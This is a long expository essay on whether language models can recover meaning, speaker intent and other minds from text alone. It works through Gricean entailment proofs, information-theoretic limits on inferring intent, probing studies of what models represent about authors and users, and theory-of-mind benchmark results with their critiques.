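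They assume that the text comes from Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation try to be truthful, informative and brief. In the mathematical version, a speaker who has said x in a situation w goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the information a listener gains from y after hearing x, c(y) is the effort that y costs, and α is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. If $ marks the end of a text, then x entails y exactly when

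p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares how likely speakers are to add y after x with how likely they are to stop after x. The right side makes the same comparison for speakers who have just said y and might repeat it. Neither repeating y nor stopping gives the listener new information, so the right side reflects only the effort of saying y. If x entails y, adding y after x gives the listener no new information either, so the two sides are equal.

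Suppose speakers are 100 times as likely to stop as to add a sentence that gives no new information. "I have a cat" gives no new information after either "I have two cats" or "I have a cat", so the ratio of adding it to stopping is 1/100 in both cases, and the test finds that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In the other direction, "I have two cats" does give new information after "I have a cat". If speakers add it a fifth as often as they stop, the ratio is 1/5, compared with 1/100 for repeating "I have two cats" after itself, so the test finds no entailment.

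The proof is about an ideal model that knows the true probability of every text. Estimating those probabilities by counting would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences to test four-word sentences, roughly the number GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. A model that generalises from one sentence to another might need far fewer. But the test relies on the probability of saying the same thing twice. Such repetition is rare in real text, so training does little to improve a model's estimate of its probability.

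Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a theorem that does not require Gricean speakers. It applies to any relation between the meanings of sentences, such as entailment or contradiction. An ideal model's probabilities determine which sentences stand in that relation, provided that any change in the relation would change the probability of at least one text. This condition is very weak, since what sentences mean affects what people write.

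The theorem is a problem for the claim that form carries too little information, at least for relations between sentences. But it is rather abstract, since the proof gives no method for extracting those relations and does not guarantee that a computer could extract them. A learner could also know that having two cats entails having a cat without knowing what a cat is.

### Why the test came out backwards

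In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried the entailment test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of labelled sentence pairs. The models' probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, and on these collections, models that predicted text more accurately tended to score higher.

But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. According to the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, yet in the models, entailed sentences were more likely than others. Pairs that depended on "and" or "or", such as "I saw James" and "I saw James or Olivia", did follow the theory, and pairs that depended on numbers mostly did too.

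People repeat themselves much more than Gricean speakers would. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, reviews, news and other text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. After they checked the results by hand, the share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce them at most about once in 100,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another listed several faults in a restaurant's oysters and then said they were disappointing.

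Merrill, Wu and colleagues suggest that the test reverses because a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, which encourages writers to state both. If this effect is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely than others. They consider this more likely than the explanation that people repeat things in case the listener missed them. If repetition were the whole explanation, a modified test that states the first sentence several times should have restored the predicted direction, but it didn't. They admit that their account is incomplete and that the models may be misjudging some probabilities. They also note that the original proof needs a correction, because it allows rare near-contradictions to be classed as entailments.

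So the original theory was wrong about how people write, but the probabilities still contained information about entailment, as the more general theorem suggests. Researchers needed labelled examples, though, to find out which way to read it. Both accounts of the speaker also assume that writers keep track of what their readers already know or will find difficult, so some of what a model learns to predict results from writers' reasoning about other minds.

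### What a single utterance leaves open

Entailment concerns conventional meaning. Emily Cheng and Ryan Cotterell's *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (August 2026) instead proves a limit on recovering what a speaker intends.

In their model, a speaker in a context C wants to convey a meaning M and produces an utterance U. The context is everything the speaker and listener share apart from the utterance, including the place, the people and the earlier conversation. The listener infers M from U and C. A text-based system receives only U, turns it into an internal representation and guesses M from that.

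Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once one knows the utterance, and it has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about meaning that remains even for a listener who knows both the words and the context. I(M;C|U) is the information about meaning that the context adds to the words. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M|U,C) is usually small, because people in conversation mostly understand one another.

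A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are K possible meanings and a system guesses the right one with probability p, then

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The last term allows for uncertainty about which other meaning is correct when the guess is wrong.

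Suppose Marta calls out "Can you get it?" and, going by the words alone, she is equally likely to mean the phone, the door, the wine, a present or a joke. Then H(M|U) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a system were right half the time, the right side of the inequality would be 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 bits, which is less than 2.32. If it were right one time in five (p = 0.2), the right side would be 0.72 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.32 bits, just enough to satisfy the inequality. So no system that has only the words can be right more than one time in five, which is no better than guessing. If the doorbell has just rung and David heard it too, H(M|U,C) is zero, all 2.32 bits come from the context, and the inequality allows him to be right every time.

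In other cases, the inequality gives a limit on accuracy that is higher than any method can reach. If the words narrow the five meanings down to two equally likely ones, the best possible accuracy is 50%, but the inequality gives a limit of about 83%.

Cheng and Cotterell compared their limit with the performance of six models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, three of them trained on images as well as text. For each task, they trained small networks to predict the speaker's meaning from the models' internal activity.

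Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. The first task used 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, 20.3% of which had a missing pronoun, and the networks had to choose among twelve pronouns. A baseline that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, so it must have got about a quarter of the missing pronouns right. The networks did little better, and none exceeded the calculated ceiling, which the paper gives as 93% in one place and 94% in another.

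That ceiling is probably too low for someone who reads the whole line. The paper counts only 13 possible forms, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, so the calculation seems to ignore the other words, which can help. For example, a question about having chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I".

The other task came from a game in which one player describes one of three colours and the other has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the players succeeded. The networks had to estimate the target colour from the description alone. A typical description was "Darkish red". An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target in a colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each dimension. The calculated ceiling was 70%, and every model scored below it.

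The 70% ceiling for colour has a weaker basis than the ceiling for pronouns. Its proof divides the colour space into regions and assumes that any estimate close enough to the target falls in the same region. But if the target is near a border, an almost perfect estimate can fall in a neighbouring region. The 70% ceiling is therefore not a proven limit, although no model exceeded it.

### How far the limit reaches

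A native speaker of Mandarin who saw one subtitle without the scene would face the same limit as a model. She would know the language but not who was supposed to have the gum. Cheng and Cotterell argue that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent, which is true of that line's meaning. But a learner can fail to understand many single lines and still learn the language from passages that make their meaning clear.

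Passages often do, because writers put much of the context into words. In the mathematical model, the earlier conversation belongs to C, so the limit applies to a system that reads one utterance and nothing before it. Language models usually read much more. Let T be the part of the context that appears in the text they read, and R the rest. For a model that reads the whole text, the uncertainty is then

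H(M|U,T) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;R|U,T)

The last term, the information that the unwritten context would add, is the model's only disadvantage compared with a listener who was there. This disadvantage disappears if, for example, a novel says that the doorbell rang before Marta called out "Can you get it?"

The theorem also sets no useful limit on how well a model can do on false-belief tests, because their stories contain all the context a reader needs. But it gives no reason to think that a model will pass them. The same goes for transcripts of people explaining what they want, and for requests where users describe their situation.

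The limit matters much more when the text leaves out evidence about someone's state of mind, such as tone of voice. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much recordings and transcripts of single sentences reveal about the speaker. Their material included 690 lines from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, and podcast recordings labelled with ten categories of emotion. The sound carried more than ten times as much information as the words about both sarcasm and emotion. It carried only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, since English word order usually shows that.

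Someone who reads "I really love this place!" on its own can't tell whether the speaker means it. The surrounding conversation might make that clear, and Yadavalli and colleagues stress that they looked only at single sentences. They also measured information by training classifiers, so a better classifier might have extracted more information from the words.

An assistant is in a similar position when a user asks it to shorten an email and doesn't mention that the recipient is a boss who is already annoyed. Training can teach a model which facts are likely, but no amount of it can recover a fact that the request neither states nor hints at. The assistant can, however, ask the user. Cheng and Cotterell consider only a single one-way message, so their limit does not apply to a listener who can ask a clarifying question such as "Get what?"

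## Why predicting text may require modelling the people behind it

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) gives a reason to expect a program trained only to guess the next word to learn to represent people's beliefs and wishes. These are among the causes of what people write, so a program that can infer a writer's beliefs and wishes from the first half of a text should predict the second half better. Theorems about text don't provide such a reason, because they concern what an ideal learner could extract from it.

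### Writers as hidden causes

Andreas borrows a model of action from philosophy, in which beliefs and desires produce intentions, and intentions produce acts. His version for writing has three steps, where the sign ~ marks a random draw from a probability distribution:

1. A writer comes from some population, with beliefs B and desires D: (B, D) ~ p(B, D).
2. The writer forms a communicative intention I that fits them: I ~ p(I | B, D).
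3. The writer puts the intention into words, the utterance U: U ~ p(U | I).

The training data contain only U. But the best possible prediction still depends on the hidden steps. If h is a hypothesis about the writer and c is the text so far, the laws of probability give

p(next word | c) = Σₕ p(h | c) · p(next word | h, c)

The ideal prediction averages what each possible writer would put next, weighted by how probable the text so far makes that writer. Andreas imagines a passage that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written this, so a model needs some idea of what else such a person would believe to continue the passage plausibly.

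He makes two claims about actual language models. C1 is that, while predicting text, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of other people it mentions. C2 is that these representations then drive the model's output, much as a writer's state of mind drives what the writer says. C1 could be true without C2 if a model represented what an author wanted but that representation didn't affect its output.

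Neither claim follows from the equation, which only describes the numbers an ideal predictor would produce. Any procedure that produces the same numbers has the same loss, whether or not any part of it corresponds to h.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its one author believes. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles with no author labels. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a running summary, called its hidden state.

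The benefit of working out the author can be calculated by hand if the two sets of beliefs have no statements in common and are the same size, and each statement is an independent draw. An A-author then always writes A-statements, a B-author never does, and an O-author does so half the time. Before the first statement, all three types are equally likely. Once k A-statements have appeared (k ≥ 1) and no B-statements,

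p(A-author) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)ᵏ)

| A-statements so far | Probability of an A-author | Probability that the next is an A-statement | Average loss in predicting which kind comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.65 bits |
| 5 | 32/33 (97%) | 65/66 (98.5%) | 0.11 bits |

A single B-statement after that would rule out an A-author and bring the prediction back to one half.

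In the experiment, a simple classifier using the LSTM's hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. If each token was one statement, even a perfect reasoner working under the same assumptions would be wrong about 2% of the time, because O-authors write a third of the articles and have a one in 16 chance of starting with five statements of the same kind. Andreas also tested C2 by starting the LSTM from the average hidden state for A-type articles. It then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Without this intervention, 31% of its articles fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author and 36% fitted only an O-author.

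These results are very clear, but the authors in this world are very simple. The LSTM could have achieved the results just by recording whether A-statements and B-statements had appeared so far. The experiment gives no way to decide whether such a record is a representation of the author's beliefs or a tally. These authors also want nothing and have no readers, so the experiment doesn't test for desires and intentions.

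*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar hidden variable, whether a passage is truthful. Each artificial passage made two claims, such as one about a country's capital and one about a politician's nationality. Both claims were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both were random. A model that uses the first claim to judge whether the passage is truthful saves up to H₂(ρ) bits when predicting the second, where H₂ is the measure of uncertainty used in Fano's inequality. That is 1 bit if half the passages are truthful, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. At 99%, a small network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but learned to separate truthful passages from false ones only after about 7,500. A model may therefore gain very little from recognising types of writer that are rare in its training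 text, and may learn to do so late.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a related effect in Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. This fits a hypothesis in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful writers. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real writing is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues show that events labelled "certainly false" appear in the same news article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label marks events that the article reports as not having happened, and an honest reporter may describe several of those.

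### Attitudes in product reviews

Some of the earliest evidence from real text comes from product reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a kind of LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. The LSTM never saw the star ratings, but one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. A cut-off on that unit's value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. (Andreas gives the 92% as accuracy on the Amazon ratings, which seems to be a slip.) The LSTM wrote favourable reviews when the researchers held the unit at a positive value, and complaints with some stray praise when they held it at a negative one.

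Andreas takes this as evidence for both his claims, with the author's intention to express a positive or negative attitude as the hidden cause. Tracking that attitude helps a model predict the text, because someone who calls a hammock garbage at the start of a review is unlikely to recommend it later.

But sentiment can often be detected from short phrases. A classifier that used sequences of up to three words, and learned from labelled examples, scored 91.9% on the same film reviews. The unit also tracks only the attitude that a review expresses. Someone paid to praise a hammock they have never used may write exactly what a delighted customer writes. Distinguishing the two writers would not help a model predict their reviews until something they wrote differed.

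### How minds get into text

Text contains much fuller evidence of what people think than the attitudes expressed in reviews. Some of it comes from narration. A narrator can state a belief that no observer could see, as in "David thought the wine was still in the garage", then say what David had missed and where he went next. Children have to infer beliefs largely from what people say and do, whereas in novels the belief often appears beside the behaviour.

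Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that continuing a story requires modelling its characters and its implied author. In their example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Characters complicate Andreas's scheme because its equations include only the writer. A character acts on his beliefs because an author decided that he would. A model therefore learns about characters' minds from how authors imagine them, including the authors' clichés and mistakes.

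Dialogue records how hearers interpret what speakers say. If Marta says "It's freezing in here" and David answers "Sorry, I'll shut the window", his reply shows that he took her remark as a request. Plays, interviews and forum threads are full of such exchanges, and of corrections such as "No, I meant the other window." Although nobody wrote these replies as annotations, they provide some of the same information as the conversations marked for success and failure that Bender and Koller recommended as a source of grounding.

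Wording can also reveal what an author never states. Someone who writes "the garage" usually expects the reader to know which garage. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so representing emotions can help a model predict text.

Answering questions about false-belief stories depends mainly on the kind of knowledge that narration provides. Working out what a user wants from an assistant depends more on dialogue and wording, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

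### What current models infer about authors and users

Current models can sometimes identify an author from wording alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. Success depended on familiarity with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but of none of the 91 stories by authors it reported not knowing. This looks more like recognising a familiar writer than working out what a stranger thinks, but it does show that a page of prose contains a lot of information about its writer.

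Researchers have also looked for representations of the user inside assistants, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes on a version of Llama 2 could identify a user's age, gender, education and social status, and concluded that the model builds an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) repeated the classification without a language model, using only counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations.

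| User attribute | Probe on the model's activity | Classifier that saw only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording made the attribute obvious. Garg says the original scores therefore cannot establish that the model represents its user, though it might.

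The strength of the cues seems to matter a great deal. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), where users began by introducing themselves, probes for attributes such as race reached 100%. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used real conversations, and the probes generally beat simple baselines only in some of the models' later layers. Topic is a likely shortcut for these probes, since what people ask about is a clue to who they are. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes identified a gender-associated style of wording more than 97% of the time, but the gender of the name at the end of a message at most 72% of the time. The style of wording changed the models' outputs but the name did not, although a name is usually more direct evidence of gender.

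*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides better evidence for C1. Kwon wrote messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders want it admired and say they are proud of it, while others ask for blunt criticism. Both kinds of message end in the same words, and Kwon trained a probe to predict what the sender wanted from the model's internal state after that ending. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on an eighth. It was right 99% of the time on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that counted words was at chance. In a harder version, the senders never said what they wanted and gave only a hint, such as that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. Probes on six assistant models were right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts.

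Word counts are a somewhat weak baseline. A word counter treats "flaws" and "weak spots" as unrelated, so a model could beat it just by grouping similar phrases, without representing a sender who wants something. But in one assistant model the probe's accuracy rose from 74% in an early layer to 100% in a later one, which suggests that the model computes more than the similarity of individual words. The test is also small, with 120 messages and only two possible goals for the sender. Within those limits, it shows that text prediction alone can teach a model to distinguish internally between people who want different things.

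C2 fared less well. The assistant version of Qwen2.5-3B avoided giving unrequested feedback to only 65% of the senders who wanted admiration, although the probe could identify their wishes perfectly. Adding a fixed pattern of activity to one of the model's later layers raised the share to 98%. Three of the six assistant models had the problem to a similar degree, and the other three mostly replied as the sender wanted.

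Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap when asking models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes on six base models separated the two kinds of text well, but counts of word sequences did too. The models' answers did not separate them, and the models often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Post-training made the answers worse on average. A wrong answer about an author therefore does not show that a model lacks the relevant information.

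### Why the incentive guarantees so little

Training rewards anything that lowers the loss, including shortcuts, so one of Andreas's own examples has two possible explanations. Lin and colleagues (2022) collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary introduction, 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Andreas suggests that the models were simulating an author who wanted to inform people, but they might only have learned that accurate answers tend to follow careful-sounding text. To separate these explanations, one would need text from authors whose tone doesn't match their aims, such as a swindler who writes politely and carefully.

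A deeper model of people improves prediction only where the shortcut fails, which may not happen often in ordinary text. Suppose a shortcut predicts where a returning character will look with 95% accuracy, and tracking what he saw raises this to 99%. If the model's probabilities match those rates, tracking reduces the loss by about 0.2 bits per prediction on average. If such a prediction occurs once in a million tokens, the average loss per token falls by only 0.0000002 bits. Training still adjusts the model on these predictions, but the adjustments compete with those for everything else in the text.

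Andreas notes that researchers spent decades trying to make programs discover grammatical structure in unlabelled text, and that the programs often settled on the wrong structure. Even a few dozen annotated examples helped greatly, and Andreas suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their writers' beliefs and goals might help language models too. Some training text has no communicative intention behind it, because an automated process produced it.

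Shortcuts based on vocabulary do not explain everything. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They gave the model a message from someone who had taken a painkiller for back pain, and changed only the dose. The emotion patterns changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The model had been through post-training, however, so text prediction alone may not explain the result.

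The patterns also differed from what one would expect of a complete model of a person. They tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage and the words about to come, and did not by themselves form a lasting record of how any one person felt. The model could still recover such a record from earlier parts of the text. Training to predict the next word might well produce this arrangement, since it rewards information about feelings only when that information helps with prediction.

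### What prediction error tests

Bender and Koller considered whether a learner could infer intents, and said that trying to reconstruct them from form is hopeless without some way to form and test guesses about them. On Andreas's account, prediction itself provides a kind of test.

Marta's remark that it is freezing could be a request or only an observation. Suppose a model has learned that David will say he'll shut the window with probability 0.6 if it is a request and 0.1 if it is an observation. If the model gives the two readings equal weight, it assigns that reply a probability of 0.35. When David does give that reply, the model's loss is 1.51 bits, whereas it would have been 0.74 bits if the model had given all the weight to the request reading. Training therefore pushes the model towards treating such remarks as requests, even without a label for what Marta wanted.

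Prediction can test a model's judgements about people only against what appears in the text. If a lie never comes out and never affects what the liar writes, a model that treats it as sincere predicts the text just as well. The model also can't choose what to test. A child who is unsure whether "it" means the ball can fetch the ball and see what happens, while a model in pretraining gets whatever sentence the author wrote next. When its prediction is wrong, the error doesn't show whether it misjudged Marta's wishes, David's manners or the author's sense of humour.

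Prediction error also doesn't depend on what words refer to. If someone replaced each word in the training text with its own arbitrary code, a model that treats words as arbitrary symbols would reach the same loss. This supports Bender and Koller's point that nothing in training connects "window" to windows. But the coded text would still preserve the differences between remarks that lead someone to act and remarks that don't, and between characters who saw an object being moved and characters who missed it. So text prediction can test guesses about how wants and beliefs relate to what people say and do next, which is most of what false-belief stories test.

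### Modelling an intention and having one

The encyclopedia model can imitate an A-type author without being one, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer intends without intending to kill anyone. Andreas asks whether the model as a whole is an agent with communicative intent, and answers "Clearly not", because the beliefs it expresses are not consistent from one article to the next.

His reason applies less well to assistants. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and the model then mostly speaks as that character. They attribute beliefs and goals to the character but are more cautious about attributing them to the model that produces it. If an assistant keeps the same apparent beliefs and aims across thousands of conversations, inconsistency is no longer a good reason to deny that it has beliefs and aims.

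In Grice's strict sense, a communicative intention is an intention to change a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention. Stone and Stojnić see nothing in how chatbots work that justifies attributing such a specific intention to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require less, allowing that a speaker can have an implicit intention they could not report. But they reject Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a general intention to belong to a language community might be enough, since using an ambiguous word often requires a specific intention on that occasion.

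Experiments on C2 can show that a representation of somebody's intention controls the text a model produces. Whether the model itself has that intention depends on whether having an intention takes anything more than a representation that plays the right causal role, and philosophers disagree about that.

Whether a model has intentions of its own may matter less to the dispute over understanding than it seems. Bender and Koller define understanding as retrieving the intent behind someone else's words, which a hearer can do without intending anything in return. Their definition therefore makes C1 the more important claim. Kwon's probes suggest that a base model can distinguish a sender who wants praise from one who wants criticism. Bender and Koller could still reply that distinguishing two wants falls well short of retrieving either if nothing connects them to the world where people have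 them.

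## Theory-of-mind tests on released assistants

Most of the public argument about language models and minds has been about test scores. It grew quickly in early 2023, when Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reported how a series of language models did on 40 false-belief tasks. Scores rose with each release, from about 40% for an early version of GPT-3 to 95% for GPT-4. Kosinski suggested that models might pick up the ability as a by-product of learning to predict language, because stories and conversations are full of people whose beliefs conflict.

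### Sixteen answers for one mark

The first version of Kosinski's study had no true-belief controls. After reviewers criticized it, Kosinski rewrote the stories and added these controls. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, appeared in a journal in 2024.

Half of its 40 tasks follow Maxi's story, in which somebody moves an object. The other half use the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer devised in 1987. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate".

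Each task has eight versions. Three are controls in which Sam ends up with a true belief because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes him. Another four versions swap the popcorn and the chocolate throughout. A model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly to solve the task. Someone guessing between two words would do that once in 65,536 attempts on average. Even a model that got each sentence right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would solve only about 19% of the tasks.

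GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, including 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the others. GPT-3.5 and the last version of GPT-3 each solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski equates GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, using averages from studies pooled by Wellman and colleagues. The comparison is loose because those children took different tests and, unlike the models, did not need 16 right answers to get credit for a task.

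The last version of GPT-3 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Much of GPT-3's early success must have come from response patterns that happened to suit false-belief stories, such as repeating what was written on the label.

Kosinski also found that models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated almost perfectly (0.98), and took this as a sign of a single underlying ability to detect false beliefs. But most of the eleven models scored at or near zero on both, and the later ones were better at nearly everything, so general improvement would produce the same correlation.

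### Irony, hints and faux pas

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five kinds of story, 15 times each, and compared the answers with those of 250 people. Both people and models made almost no mistakes on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining misdirection and similar behaviour in a set called the strange stories.

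GPT-4 did worse on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that this wasn't clear from the story. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, got every faux pas question right in all but one of its runs.

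Strachan and colleagues were suspicious of both results. When they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They then wrote three versions of new stories, one suggesting that the speaker didn't know, one suggesting that the speaker knew, and one neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the version in which the speaker knew from the neutral one. Its high score on the original test came from a tendency to answer that people don't know things, which was always correct on that test. GPT-4 had made the inference but avoided stating it as a conclusion, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid unsupported statements.

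### Beliefs about beliefs

Adults also follow beliefs about other beliefs. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) call the number of nested mental states in a statement its order. "Marta knows that David believes that she wants the wine chilled" has order three. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about mental states and ten about plain facts, and asked whether each statement was true. The study appeared in January 2026, but they collected the models' answers between February 2023 and January 2024.

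| Statements | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Order 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Order 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| Order 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| Order 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All mental-state statements | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| Facts | 98% | 94% | 94% |

Each of the 29,259 participants judged a single statement, which makes about 209 people per statement. Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct if the majority got it right, so the human score of 90% is the share of statements that the majority judged correctly. A typical individual would probably have done worse, so GPT-4's near-tie is more impressive than it looks.

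GPT-4's lead over people at order six is uncertain. Each order has only 14 different statements, which the models saw in four formats, and Street and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and people at that order. They found a significant difference only at order five, where people did better. The other three models scored between 50% and 59%, and one of them, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything.

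### The transparent bag

The best-known failures come from Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Kosinski's paper. In the original popcorn story, GPT-3.5 had given "chocolate" a probability of 99% as Sam's belief. Ullman changed the bag to clear plastic, so that Sam still reads the label but can also see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%.

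Ullman made seven other changes to the two stories. In one, Sam cannot read. In another, she filled the bag and wrote the misleading label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. One change was to ask where Mark, instead of John, thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks it is in the basket, even though he moved it himself.

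The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked indirectly what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer for the transparent bag, "popcorn", a higher probability than the wrong one (58% to 36%). Ullman had first reported a wrong answer to this question, but an accidental double space in the prompt had caused it. The model gave a very high probability to Mark *thinking* the cat is in the basket, but only 54% to his *looking* there. In all eight altered stories, the wrong answer was more probable after "believes" or "thinks" than after the indirect question. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found that "thinks" also makes people more likely to attribute false beliefs.

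Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, nobody would say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it was doing something other than multiplying. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, which is little evidence of how often a model fails. A model might also have failed the transparent-bag task only because it did not understand transparency.

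*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) addressed the first objection by applying Ullman's kinds of change across Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container questions correctly, well below chance. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) addressed the second by adding small pieces of information to 14 transparent-container stories to find out which one GPT-4 was missing. Each version was run 20 times.

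| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Stating explicitly that people could see inside the container made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's explanation. GPT-4 answered correctly only when the story said that the character recognised what she saw. Pi and colleagues call this a missing common-sense inference and conclude that models do more than match patterns but lack robust theory of mind. I would give the failure more weight, because false-belief tasks are largely meant to test whether a model can infer what someone knows from what she sees, and saying that she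 recognises the contents nearly gives the answer away.

### Stories chosen because models fail them

Ullman altered stories by hand. Sclar and colleagues automated this in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) with a program that builds stories from simple events, such as characters entering, leaving, moving objects and telling each other things. The program uses a search method called A* to find the combinations that a model handles worst. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that, on the selected stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right.

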